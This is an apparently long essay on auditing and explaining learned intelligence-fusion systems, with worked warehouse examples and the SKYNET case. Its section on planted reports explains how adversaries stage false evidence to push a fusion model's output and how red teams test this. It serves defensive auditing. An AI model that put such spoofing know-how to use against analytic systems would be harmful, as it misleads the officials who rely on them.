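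Agencies could limit the model to reading each report and proposing a likelihood ratio, and use a few lines of ordinary code to multiply the ratios. Every source would then have a visible weight, and an analyst could overrule the 5 for the informant. It would still be hard to establish why the model proposed a 5, but each unexplained step would be small, and someone who knows the informant could challenge the number. For judgements that an analyst must defend, this seems better than a fluent paragraph from the model, even if the paragraph is more often right about which reports belong together.

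### Why people cannot see the reasons

A system is opaque when the people who rely on its output or review it cannot find out why the system produced it. Complexity is only one cause. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity. The paper is about civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but its distinctions carry over well to intelligence.

The first form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A vendor may refuse to reveal how its gate works because competitors would copy it, and an agency may refuse because an adversary who knew the weights would know which source to fake. Contracts, inspection rights or a court order can remove this opacity, but a new explanation method cannot, because someone already has the explanation and is withholding it.

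The second source of opacity is lack of technical skill. Every step of the logistic combiner is visible, but an official who doesn't understand logarithms will get little from "+1.10". Training helps, as do staff who can explain the numbers. Better explanations also help. For the original warehouse sum, "without the intercept, the probability would be 0.69" states the same fact in words that most officials can use.

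Burrell's third form of opacity arises from how learned models work and the scale at which they operate, and it remains even after full disclosure. A skilled reviewer who has every parameter of the gated model and both days' inputs can reproduce the 0.91 exactly. She still cannot easily tell why the network scored the cloudy image at −1, because the reason lies in thousands of training cases that jointly shaped the parameters. Research on explanation targets this form, and Blasch and colleagues had it in mind when they called reliance on "black boxes" in national security potentially disastrous. Better methods could remove part of it, most plausibly where a model has a few distinct inputs that a reviewer can change one at a time. When a language model reads twenty overlapping reports, a method can measure how the output changes if one report is removed, but it cannot show how the model weighed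 the sources, because the model never did so.

Intelligence work adds a fourth form of opacity, absent from Burrell's civilian examples. Agencies keep their most sensitive sources in compartments, which only people with a specific permission may enter, whatever their general clearance. A fusion system may take in reports from compartments that its user cannot enter. The analyst might then learn that "source 17" supplied two thirds of the weight on the cloudy day, but have no way to find out whether source 17 is a minister or a driver who repeats gossip. Although one could count this as secrecy, it differs in that the information is withheld from the person who has to sign the assessment.

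A better explanation method can expose what a compartment is meant to hide. If an analyst can switch sources off one by one and see how the probability changes, a large unexplained drop reveals that the agency has a well-placed source on this warehouse. An agency that wants to protect its sources and still have its assessments checked has to give someone, such as a reviewer, access to everything. The reviewer can then open source 17's file and tell the analyst whether two thirds is too much.

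## How learned fusion goes wrong and how it can be audited

A reviewer who can open source 17's file still needs to know what kind of error to look for. Learned fusion models fail in a few recurring ways, and an outsider can often expose the fault without understanding the model's parameters. An audit is a check of a system's performance and records by someone who did not build or operate it. Much of the work is feeding the system altered cases and seeing how its output changes.

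### Two reports from one rumour

The warehouse sum reached 0.87 on the assumption that the image, the intercept and the informant were independent. Suppose instead that a driver tells his cousin by phone that a delivery of missiles is coming, an agency intercepts the call, and the cousin repeats the story in a café where the informant is sitting. The agency has two reports of one rumour. A reasonable rule is to count only the stronger report, which is the informant's, with its ratio of 5:

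1/9 × 4 × 5 = 20/9

The probability falls to 0.69, and "very likely" becomes "likely".

A fitted model may already correct for part of this, since a low weight like the intercept's 0.5 can reflect past overlap with informants. But that weight is an average over past cases, so it is too high when two reports share an origin and too low when they do not.

To test for double counting, an auditor takes a finished case, adds a second copy of the informant's report and runs the case again. The output should not change. The plain Bayesian sum fails this test, going from 0.87 to 0.97, because nothing in the arithmetic identifies a copy. Software can remove exact duplicates, so the auditor should also try a paraphrase, a translation and an allied service's summary of the same report. If a language model writes the output, she has to run each version many times and compare the averages, since the wording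 varies between runs. She should also add a genuinely independent report and check that the output does change, because a system could otherwise pass by ignoring every human source after the first.

The copy test shows only whether the software can handle duplication that is visible in the reports. Two real reports may share an origin that isn't stated in either. To find it, the auditor has to trace provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of information and every step it passed through. Compartments make this harder. Two agencies may be paying the same man under different code names, and an analyst who sees only "source 17" and "source 22" cannot tell that they are the same person.

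### Rare targets

Suppose an agency scans the records of 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Its model detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 112 is correct.

The model is very good. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001, or 900, far higher than any in the warehouse example. But the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, and multiplying them by 900 still gives a probability below 1%. For half the alerts to be right at the same detection rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about nine people in a million.

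Ordinary test results hide this problem. Engineers usually test on a set with far more positive cases than real life contains, because a realistic set would need millions of records. On a set of 1,000 planners and 1,000 other people, the same model gives 900 true alerts and one false one. Overall accuracy also misleads, because a program that never flags anybody is right about 99.999% of the 10 million. The auditor should ask how many false alerts the system produces at the real frequency of the target. If nobody knows that frequency, she should calculate the number for several plausible frequencies. Babuta and colleagues wanted people without technical training to be able to interpret a system's margins of error. "About one in 112 alerts like this is right" would meet that requirement better than a score of 0.97.

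Fusion can help. A second source with a likelihood ratio of 900 would raise the probability from just under 1% to 89% if it were independent of the first. Few sources are that strong, and a source that only rewords the first model's alert adds no evidence.

### SKYNET

The best-documented public case is an American attempt to find couriers through their phones. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces top-secret slides, dated 5 June 2012, from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The agency started with the phones of seven couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million seen in Pakistan. It turned metadata, the records of when and where phones connected, into 80 features, such as how many different cell sites a phone had used. The SKYNET program drew on only one kind of source, so it was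 not strictly fusion, but its errors are typical of any system that scores people. The approach is still relevant because, as Voutaz points out, most communications are now encrypted, which leaves analysts with little except metadata.

With so few known couriers, the engineers hid one phone at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked how the hidden phone ranked against 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. Their main model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose results the software combines. The slides give these results:

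| Method | False alarms if the model misses half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

(The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the hidden courier's place in the ranking, so a courier in first place scores 1 and one in tenth place scores 1/10.)

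Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false positives in a large population. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* multiplied a rate of 0.18% by 55 million and got about 99,000 false positives. The better model's rate of 0.008% would give about 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, a number invented here for illustration, that model would find 50 of them, and one in 89 flagged phones would belong to a courier.

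The rates are very uncertain because they rest on small counts. Catching four of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is eight phones. Adding training phones lowered the random forest's false-alarm rate but worsened its mean reciprocal rank, so which version was better depends on the measure. The closing slide lists 0.008% and "~1/10" together, although they come from different models.

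In the defence of the agency's engineers, they worked mainly with a ranked list rather than with thousands of alerts, and its top 500 included 21 phones already under surveillance, over thirty times as many as chance would produce. But the top 500 also contained 479 other phones. According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to a man who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militant groups may well travel as a courier does, so the model could have been right about his movements even if he was not a courier.

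People still disagree about what the agency did with the scores. Ars Technica's article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* linked the slides to a remark by a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, "we kill people based on metadata", and suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. The data scientist Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether targeting was based on the scores at all. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* thought it more likely that operators, analysts and commanders considered such tools alongside other sources.

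The slides are good evidence that the score alone could not have justified killing anyone. But they are only weak evidence that anyone died because of a score, since their findings are described as preliminary and concern surveillance, not air strikes.

### Labels that repeat old judgements

The extra phones that improved SKYNET's false-alarm rate came from the agency's own archive. Engineers searched past reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they contained, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This was weak evidence that a phone's owner was a courier, because a report can contain both the word and the number of someone who isn't one. The travel filter made the problem worse, because the model was supposed to learn how couriers travel and the engineers had chosen its examples partly by how they travelled.

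The agency's check on live data had a related weakness. Phones were under surveillance because somebody had earlier judged them worth watching. Finding 21 such phones near the top of the model's ranking shows that the ranking matched those earlier judgments, and both could have been wrong in the same way.

This can inflate a test result. Suppose analysts correctly judged 80% of past warehouses, and a model trained on their judgements agrees with them in 95% of new cases. The vendor may advertise 95%, but the model's true accuracy is between 75% and 85%, depending on how often it is right when it disagrees with the analysts.

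Even labels from physical inspection can mislead. Inspectors mostly enter warehouses that analysts already suspect, so the training data contain few ordinary-looking warehouses and the model has little basis for judging them. If the model then decides where inspectors go next, this gap in the data persists because inspectors are rarely sent to ordinary-looking warehouses.

An auditor can expose the fault by scoring the model against a small set of cases that someone has verified independently of the analysts. Some of those cases should be places that nobody suspected. Agencies may resist this because sending inspectors or a drone to thirty randomly chosen warehouses is expensive, and most of the warehouses will hold ordinary goods such as grain. A cheaper check is to have several analysts label the same old cases without seeing each other's answers or the original labels. If they often disagree,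 the labels are too unreliable to train on, though agreement would not prove them right.

### Changes after training

A model fitted to last year's cases may be wrong about this year's, a problem engineers call drift or shift. In the warehouse example, if the adversary moves most of its missiles elsewhere and only 2% of such warehouses now hold any, the correct result for the same three reports is 0.55, but a model that still assumes 10% gives 0.87. If farmers instead start covering their grain trucks with netting, the image's ratio may fall from 4 down to 1, and the correct result is then 0.63.

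These two changes are hard to detect because the inputs look the same as before. A netted grain truck looks like a netted missile truck, so only inspections or other later evidence will reveal that netting no longer indicates missiles. If a new satellite camera makes every picture slightly bluer, however, software can easily detect the change by comparing this month's pictures with the training pictures, and raise an alarm. Blasch and colleagues want future systems to have thresholds for this kind of monitoring.

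Engineers often test a model by splitting past cases at random, fitting the model to one part and testing it on the other. This hides drift because both parts mix old and new cases. An auditor should split the cases by date instead, for example by fitting the model to cases up to 2023 and testing it separately on 2024 and 2025. If performance falls from one year to the next, it is probably even worse in the current year. Voutaz illustrates one remedy, in which engineers keep a group of models and add a new one whenever drift occurs. That requires fresh cases with known answers, which the agency often lacks.

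### A broken feed

An intercept can be missing because the antenna was working and picked up nothing, or because the antenna was off. If the antenna was working, the missing intercept is evidence against missiles, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5, and the probability that the warehouse holds missiles is 0.53. If the antenna was off, the calculation should leave out the intercept and use only the image and the informant, which gives a probability of 0.69.

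Software that records a zero both when a sensor picks up nothing and when it has no power treats a power cut as evidence that the warehouse is empty. Filling the gap with an average value, another common practice, makes the system act as though a typical intercept had arrived. In learned models, the mere existence of a report can also affect the output. If an agency points satellites mostly at places it already suspects, the model may learn to give a high weight to the existence of an image, whatever it shows.

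The auditor switches off each feed in turn, first marking it as broken and then as working but reporting nothing. The two outputs should differ, and the user should see a warning when the feed is marked as broken. The auditor should also switch off feeds in combination, because feeds fail together in bad weather or under jamming, when commanders may need the system most. If the probability rises when a supporting source drops out, as it did in the gated model, the rise needs an explanation, though it isn't necessarily an error.

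### Planted reports

Adversaries also plant evidence. They can stage activity for a satellite to record, talk on a line they expect an agency to intercept, or pass stories to someone they know is an informant. They can also pollute open sources that later become training data.

An analyst can put a limit on how much a report proves if she can estimate the chance of deception. Let d be the probability that an adversary without missiles would stage this report. The probability of the report appearing is then at least d if the warehouse is empty and at most 1 if it holds missiles, so the report's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/d. If d is 0.1, the ratio is at most 10, however vivid the report is.

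The effect is stronger when one operation could produce all the reports. With missiles in the warehouse, the three reports appear together with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Without missiles and without deception, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004, which gives the familiar ratio of 60. Now allow a 10% chance that an adversary without missiles would stage all three:

0.24 / (0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1) = 2.3

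The probability that the warehouse holds missiles falls from 0.87 to 0.20. Even a 1% chance of such an operation lowers it to 0.66. Agreement among three different kinds of source is therefore much less reassuring when an opponent can reach all three.

Learned models cannot easily make this correction on their own. Agencies can label and train on the deceptions they discover, but an undiscovered deception stays in the training data with the wrong label and leads the model to give more weight to the source the adversary controlled.

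In a suitable test, a red team, which plays the adversary, writes false reports and feeds them to an isolated copy of the system. The team counts how many separate sources it has to control before the output crosses the level at which an official would act. If one is enough, the agency should require another kind of confirmation before anyone acts on the output. The test results need more protection than the system because they amount to a list of its weak points.

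### Calibration

A system could pass all the tests with altered inputs and still give probabilities that are consistently too high. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the judgements it rates at 80% come true. An auditor checks this by grouping past outputs into probability bands and comparing each band with the outcomes. She can check written assessments the same way, because Directive 203 assigns fixed ranges to terms such as "likely". Between 55% and 80% of the events that a drafting tool calls "likely" should happen.

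A common summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A system that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. A judgement of 0.87 that a warehouse holds missiles scores 0.017 if it does and 0.757 if it doesn't, so one mistake at that confidence adds as much to the total as about 45 successes.

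The score combines two qualities that an auditor should assess separately. Suppose three systems assess 100 warehouses, ten of which hold missiles. The second and third systems both pick out ten warehouses as likely to hold missiles, and six of those ten do.

| System | Probability for the promising ten | Probability for the other 90 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
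| Sorts well and is calibrated | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| Sorts well and is overconfident | 0.90 | 0.044 | 0.071 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it does not distinguish one warehouse from another. An auditor who looks only at calibration might still prefer it to the third. The third system has a better Brier score, but its assessments of "0.90" are wrong four times in ten, and an auditor who looks only at the Brier score would miss this overconfidence.

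For rare targets, the Brier score is close to meaningless on its own. A program that gives all 10 million people a probability of zero scores 0.00001, which looks much better than any of the warehouse systems' scores. The auditor has to compare the system's score with that of such a trivial program, or go back to counting false alerts.

### Why calibration checks take years

Suppose the true rate behind a system's "80%" judgements is only 70%. With ten resolved cases, an auditor would expect seven to have come true, and a perfectly calibrated system would produce seven or fewer about a third of the time. She needs more cases. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated system and want an 80% chance of catching a faulty one. The standard formula then gives:

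n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the error. Detecting a true rate of 60% would take about 36 cases, but detecting a true rate of 75% would take over 500. All these figures apply to one band of probability and assume that the cases are independent. Forty judgements about one war that all depend on whether the same general is bluffing are closer to one independent case than to forty.

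If an analytic desk issues forty "80%" judgements a year and learns the truth about half of them, it will need nearly seven years to collect 137 known outcomes. By then the supplier will have replaced the model several times, and the finding will apply to a mixture of versions that nobody uses any more. An agency can shorten the wait by combining cases from many desks or by testing only for larger errors. It can also run each new version on old cases, but this is risky with language models. Their training text may include news reports of how those cases ended, so a model can look like a good forecaster because it has effectively seen the answers.

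Acting on a forecast can also distort the record of its accuracy. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and no attack comes, the record shows a false alarm, even though the warning may have been correct. Analysts should therefore state the conditions of each forecast ("if the border stays as it is, an attack is likely"), and auditors should set aside cases in which someone acted on the warning.

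### When nobody learns the truth

Many cases never resolve, and the ones that do are not a random sample. Suppose a system assigns 80% probability to each of 200 judgements, only 100 resolve, and 75 of those come true. The reported rate is 75%, but the real rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. Reporting only the 75% implies that the unresolved cases are like the resolved ones. An agency has no particular reason to believe this, since missiles that an adversary hides well, for example, are the least likely to come to light.

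An auditor can still run the copy, feed and deception tests, since none of them requires knowing the truth. She can also check that the system gives the same answer when the same reports arrive in a different order, and that the probabilities it gives for "missiles" and "no missiles" in separate queries add up to 1. Failing either check proves a fault, but a system can pass both and still be wrong, because they test only consistency.

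Agencies can also create test cases with known answers. During an exercise, a friendly army can move its own equipment or decoys while the fusion system analyzes the usual feeds. Evaluators can then compare the system's assessments with the actual movements the same evening. But friendly forces behave differently from an adversary's, so good results are encouraging but don't show that the system would perform as well against an adversary.

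Analysts can test a system's judgments about intentions by breaking the large question into smaller ones whose answers can be checked later. They may never learn whether a government meant to use its missiles last spring, but they can often find out whether it moved fuel to the depot by April or cancelled leave for the crews. If a system does badly on these smaller questions, analysts shouldn't trust it on the large one. Doing well on them isn't enough to justify that trust, because intentions can change without any movement to observe.

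In the remaining cases, an auditor can only judge the process. She can give the same reports to two teams of analysts who have not seen the system's output, then compare their judgements with that output. A large difference identifies cases that deserve a closer look, though it doesn't show who is wrong. Of these methods, exercises seem most worthwhile for a system that tracks equipment, and blind comparison for one that drafts text.

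### What it takes to replay an assessment

All of this work, and any inquiry after a failure, depends on being able to rerun an old assessment. An agency has to store six things when the system produces the output, because it cannot reconstruct most of them later.

- Inputs: the reports and images exactly as the system received them, with the grades they had that day and the status of each feed. If software selected twenty passages from thousands, the record should include the ranking, so that a reviewer can see what came twenty-first.
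- Provenance: where each item came from and what happened to it on the way, including translation, transcription and any label that other software added. Without it, nobody can check for shared origins.
- Model version: the exact parameters, or an identifier that the supplier guarantees to keep available. A product name is not enough, because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name.
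- Settings and prompts: thresholds, standing instructions to a language model, any random seed, and the analyst's questions. The earlier attempts matter as well. An analyst who asked five times and kept the answer she liked has done something different from one who asked once.
- Output: the full result with its time, including scores that the screen did not show.
- Human edits: who changed what, when and, briefly, why. If the model wrote "likely" and the published version has "very likely", the inquiry needs to know who made the change.

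Even with complete records, including the random seed, a reviewer may not be able to reproduce a language model's text word for word, because large computers can perform the same arithmetic in a slightly different order each time. The reviewer can instead run the case fifty times and count how often the disputed sentence appears. If "very likely" appears in only four of those runs, the original assessment depended on chance.

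Such records bring together sources from many compartments, which makes them an attractive target for spies. They also conflict with rules that require agencies to delete personal data, and with the practice of recalling a report when its source turns out to be a fabricator. An agency can hide a recalled report from analysts but keep it in the sealed record, marked as withdrawn, so that a later inquiry can see the report that produced an assessment. To test whether its records are good enough, an agency can pick twenty old assessments at random and ask a team that did not work on them to reproduce them.

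### Who can audit a secret system

The obvious American candidates are the inspectors general, independent watchdogs inside each department who have cleared staff and legal rights to see records. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and of NGA, the imagery agency, announced a review of Maven on 9 September 2024 in DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2024). They issued the final report seventeen months later, on 10 February 2026.

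The public summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) credits NGA with significant progress in integrating Maven and getting it to users. But it also says the agency had no formal process for prioritizing, standardizing, or sustaining Maven's AI capabilities, and recommends that NGA write one, with milestones. The summary includes no error rates or calibration results. The full report is classified, and Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists its single recommendation as open. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) Feinberg's memo took Maven away from NGA a month later, so NGA may no longer be able to carry out the recommendation.

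Other reviews have also focused on management and compliance. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aimed to check whether both agencies had complied with legal requirements on AI and other emerging technology. Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) measured the department's intelligence work against a law with 13 requirements, two of which were primarily the department's responsibility. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA planned to assess whether the use of AI in signals intelligence followed official guidance, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*. In June 2026, Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on unfinished recommendations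 from five earlier reviews, including the one on Maven.

This work is useful because an agency without a documented process is unlikely to keep good records. But a department could comply with every requirement while its "80%" judgements came true only half the time. Some of the classified reports may contain performance tests, but the public and most of the analysts who use the systems have no way of knowing.

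Testing performance requires more access than reading policies does, and the amount depends on the test:

| What the auditor wants to check | Known outcomes needed? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, missing feeds, order of reports | No | Permission to run altered cases on an exact copy of the system |
| Resistance to planted reports | No | The same, isolated from live work |
| False alerts and calibration | Yes | Complete logs of outputs, and what agencies learned later |
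| Quality of the labels | Yes, from outside the analysts' own files | Training data and a record of who labelled them |
| Shared origins in a past assessment | No | Provenance files from every compartment involved |

Legal rights do not guarantee any of this in practice. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community has a statutory right of "direct access" to the information the office needs, regardless of classification or compartment. Yet Intelligence Community OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes substantive delays and says that the office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It often has to request them from units that may be close to the people under review, or even led by them. The office warns that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". The public list of its five completed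 and twelve ongoing projects names no audit of an AI system, though it describes one inspection only as "sensitive".

An inspector general's staff may also lack the skills to run these tests. They could bring in cleared specialists from a government laboratory, or from a company with no stake in the system or its competitors. Statutory oversight bodies could use the same specialists. Britain's Alan Turing Institute has proposed accrediting systems before analysts use them, which would move some of the testing earlier.

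Commercial secrecy hinders audits less than vendors and critics tend to assume. The checks in the first two rows of the table require only a working copy of the system, and the agency should hold the logs itself. Auditors need the vendor's cooperation mainly to get the training data and to keep old versions available. If the vendor uses another company's language model, the agency needs the same commitments from that company. The agency should write all of this into the first contract, because a vendor whose software already runs at every command has little reason to agree later.

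## Explaining how much each source counted

An audit measures how a system performs over many cases, but the analyst who has to sign one assessment needs to know how much each source counted in that case. Several methods produce an attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the output, but they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). They conclude that every method builds in its own definition of importance, and that researchers should report the definition along with the shares.

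### One warehouse, two correct answers

Take a model that has learned that the intercept repeats the informant. It multiplies the prior odds by the image's ratio of 4, then by whichever of the other two ratios is larger, the intercept's 3 or the informant's 5. With all three reports its output is 0.69, against a prior of 0.10, so there is a rise of 0.59 to explain. With only three sources, a reviewer can run the model on every combination:

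| Sources given to the model | Probability of missiles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Image | 0.31 |
| Intercept | 0.25 |
| Informant | 0.36 |
| Image and intercept | 0.57 |
| Image and informant | 0.69 |
| Intercept and informant | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.69 |

The simplest method, leaving one source out, subtracts the output without a source from the output with all of them:

- Image: 0.69 − 0.36 = 0.33
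- Informant: 0.69 − 0.57 = 0.12
- Intercept: 0.69 − 0.69 = 0

The method doesn't require these figures to add up to 0.59, and they total only 0.45. Each correctly gives the effect of losing that source alone. But the informant's 0.12 doesn't measure how much the assessment depends on his story. If he turns out to be a fabricator and the agency withdraws his report, the model still relies on the intercepted communication, which repeats the fabrication, and gives 0.57. The right answer is 0.31, so 0.38 of the original assessment depended on his story.

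Measuring each source's contribution by leaving it out fails completely when every source has an exact copy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave every language-model agent in a team an identical clone. Leaving one agent out then changes nothing, because its clone does the same work, so the method gives every agent a score of zero.

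Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoid this. The calculation adds the sources one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages:

share of source i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of sources that arrived before i, and v is the model's output for a set of sources. Three sources have six orders:

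| Order of arrival | Image adds | Informant adds | Intercept adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, intercept, informant | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Image, informant, intercept | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Intercept, image, informant | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Intercept, informant, image | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Informant, image, intercept | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Informant, intercept, image | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

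The shares add up to 0.59. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that only this way of dividing the total meets. Two sources that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares, a source that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each source's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

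The intercept gets 0 from the leave-one-out method and 0.09 from the Shapley method because they compare different situations. Leaving it out measures what it adds when the informant has already reported. The Shapley value also counts the three orders in which the intercept arrives before the informant, and the whole 0.09 comes from those. An analyst who wants to know whether a judgement would hold without a particular report should leave that report out. An agency that wants to divide credit among its collectors, perhaps to set their budgets, has more use for Shapley values.

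### Who counts as a source

Shapley values depend on how the reviewer groups the sources, which matters a great deal in intelligence, where reports often overlap. If the reviewer treats the intercept and the informant as one strand of reporting, the image gets 0.27 and the strand gets 0.32. The image is then no longer the most important source, although the model and its output are the same. Kumar and colleagues prove the general point with a duplicated input. After the two copies are merged, the input's share equals neither the old share nor the sum of the two old shares.

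Knowing which source repeated which can help. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant, proposed by Frye and colleagues, that averages only over orders in which an original comes before its copies. If records show that the caller was repeating the informant, the shares become 0.29 for the image, 0.30 for the informant and 0 for the intercept. If the call came first and the informant overheard the story in a café, they become 0.29, 0.11 and 0.19. The arithmetic is equally valid in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing where the story started.

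When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely on the intercept before retraining and on the informant afterward, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. For a fusion system, it is sensible to give up completeness and report the two as tied.

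All these shares also depend on the comparison the reviewer chooses. Removing the image lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.36. Replacing it with an image of an empty loading bay, which has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, lowers the probability to 0.12. The image therefore counted for 0.33 by the first comparison and 0.57 by the second. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of Shapley estimates with the same ambiguity. One common version replaces a removed source with values from other cases, and Kumar and colleagues object that this produces combinations that were absent from the training data. A photograph of a desert depot might be paired with a phone call about a harbour. The model's output for such a pair may be close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

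### Local formulas, gradients and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model with a simpler one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME makes many altered copies of a case with some inputs missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving copies close to the original more influence, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

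In the warehouse case, counting all eight combinations equally gives the image 0.30, the informant 0.22 and the intercept 0.10. If the software counts only the nearest copies, those with one source missing, it gives the leave-one-out figures. Whether the intercept matters therefore depends on a setting that few users see. The formula can also imitate the model poorly. With equal weights, it gives 0.40 for the image alone, where the model gives 0.31. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to the user, which seems the least the software should do.

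LIME is better at revealing that a model relies on irrelevant features than at measuring how much each input counted in a sound model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A fusion model could come to rely on the header format of one intelligence station's reports in the same way.

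A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the warehouse, it is 0.21 per unit of log-odds for both the image and the informant. It is zero for the intercept, because a slightly stronger intercept would still be weaker than the informant's report. Gradients mislead when the output is near its limit. At a probability of 0.99, they are all about 0.01 or less, even for sources whose removal would change the judgement. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients as all the inputs grow together from a baseline to their actual values.

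| Method | Image | Informant | Intercept | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | What would change if only this source disappeared? |
| Shapley values | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 | How should the whole rise be divided? |
| LIME, all combinations equal | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Which simple sum best imitates the model? |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | What would a slightly stronger report do? |
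| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0 | What did each report add as all of them grew together? |

People tend to use these numbers to predict what the model would do in a different case, and those predictions can be badly wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the output minus a baseline and which treat separable inputs separately. It proves that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the shares alone can be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising an input would raise the output. A share of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input. The theorem has exceptions, including linear models, and it doesn't mean the shares divide the total incorrectly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds constructed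 cases in which an irrelevant input gets a share and a relevant one gets none, though such cases alone don't show how common the problem is.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For three sources, that means printing the model's output for each of the eight combinations. Twenty sources have over a million combinations, so the reviewer has to choose which ones matter.

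Counterfactuals, which describe changes to the inputs that would have altered the result, are a good way to choose. Suppose an official acts only on judgements that are at least "likely" (55% or more). Removing the image lowers the judgement to "unlikely" (0.36). Removing the informant alone leaves it at "likely" (0.57), but removing both the informant and the intercept lowers it to "unlikely" (0.31). An explanation that lists only the image would be true but would omit the judgement's dependence on one rumour. Software that produces counterfactuals should therefore list all the smallest changes that would alter the result, and leave out changes that could not happen.

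Attention weights are convenient because a transformer computes them anyway, but they can mislead about how much each source counted. In the gated model described earlier, which uses a simpler version of the same idea, the image had 42% of the weight, yet removing it raised the probability. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with gradients and with leave-one-out tests. They also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. For example, if two sources both have a value of 2.0, a gate can move weight from one to the other without changing the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a possible second explanation does not make the first one false, and that trained weights still contain useful information. Their reply is fair, but it supports using attention to decide what to test rather than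 to measure how much each source counted.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model did. A faithful explanation can be alarming, as with "Posting", and an explanation can seem reasonable even though it is false.

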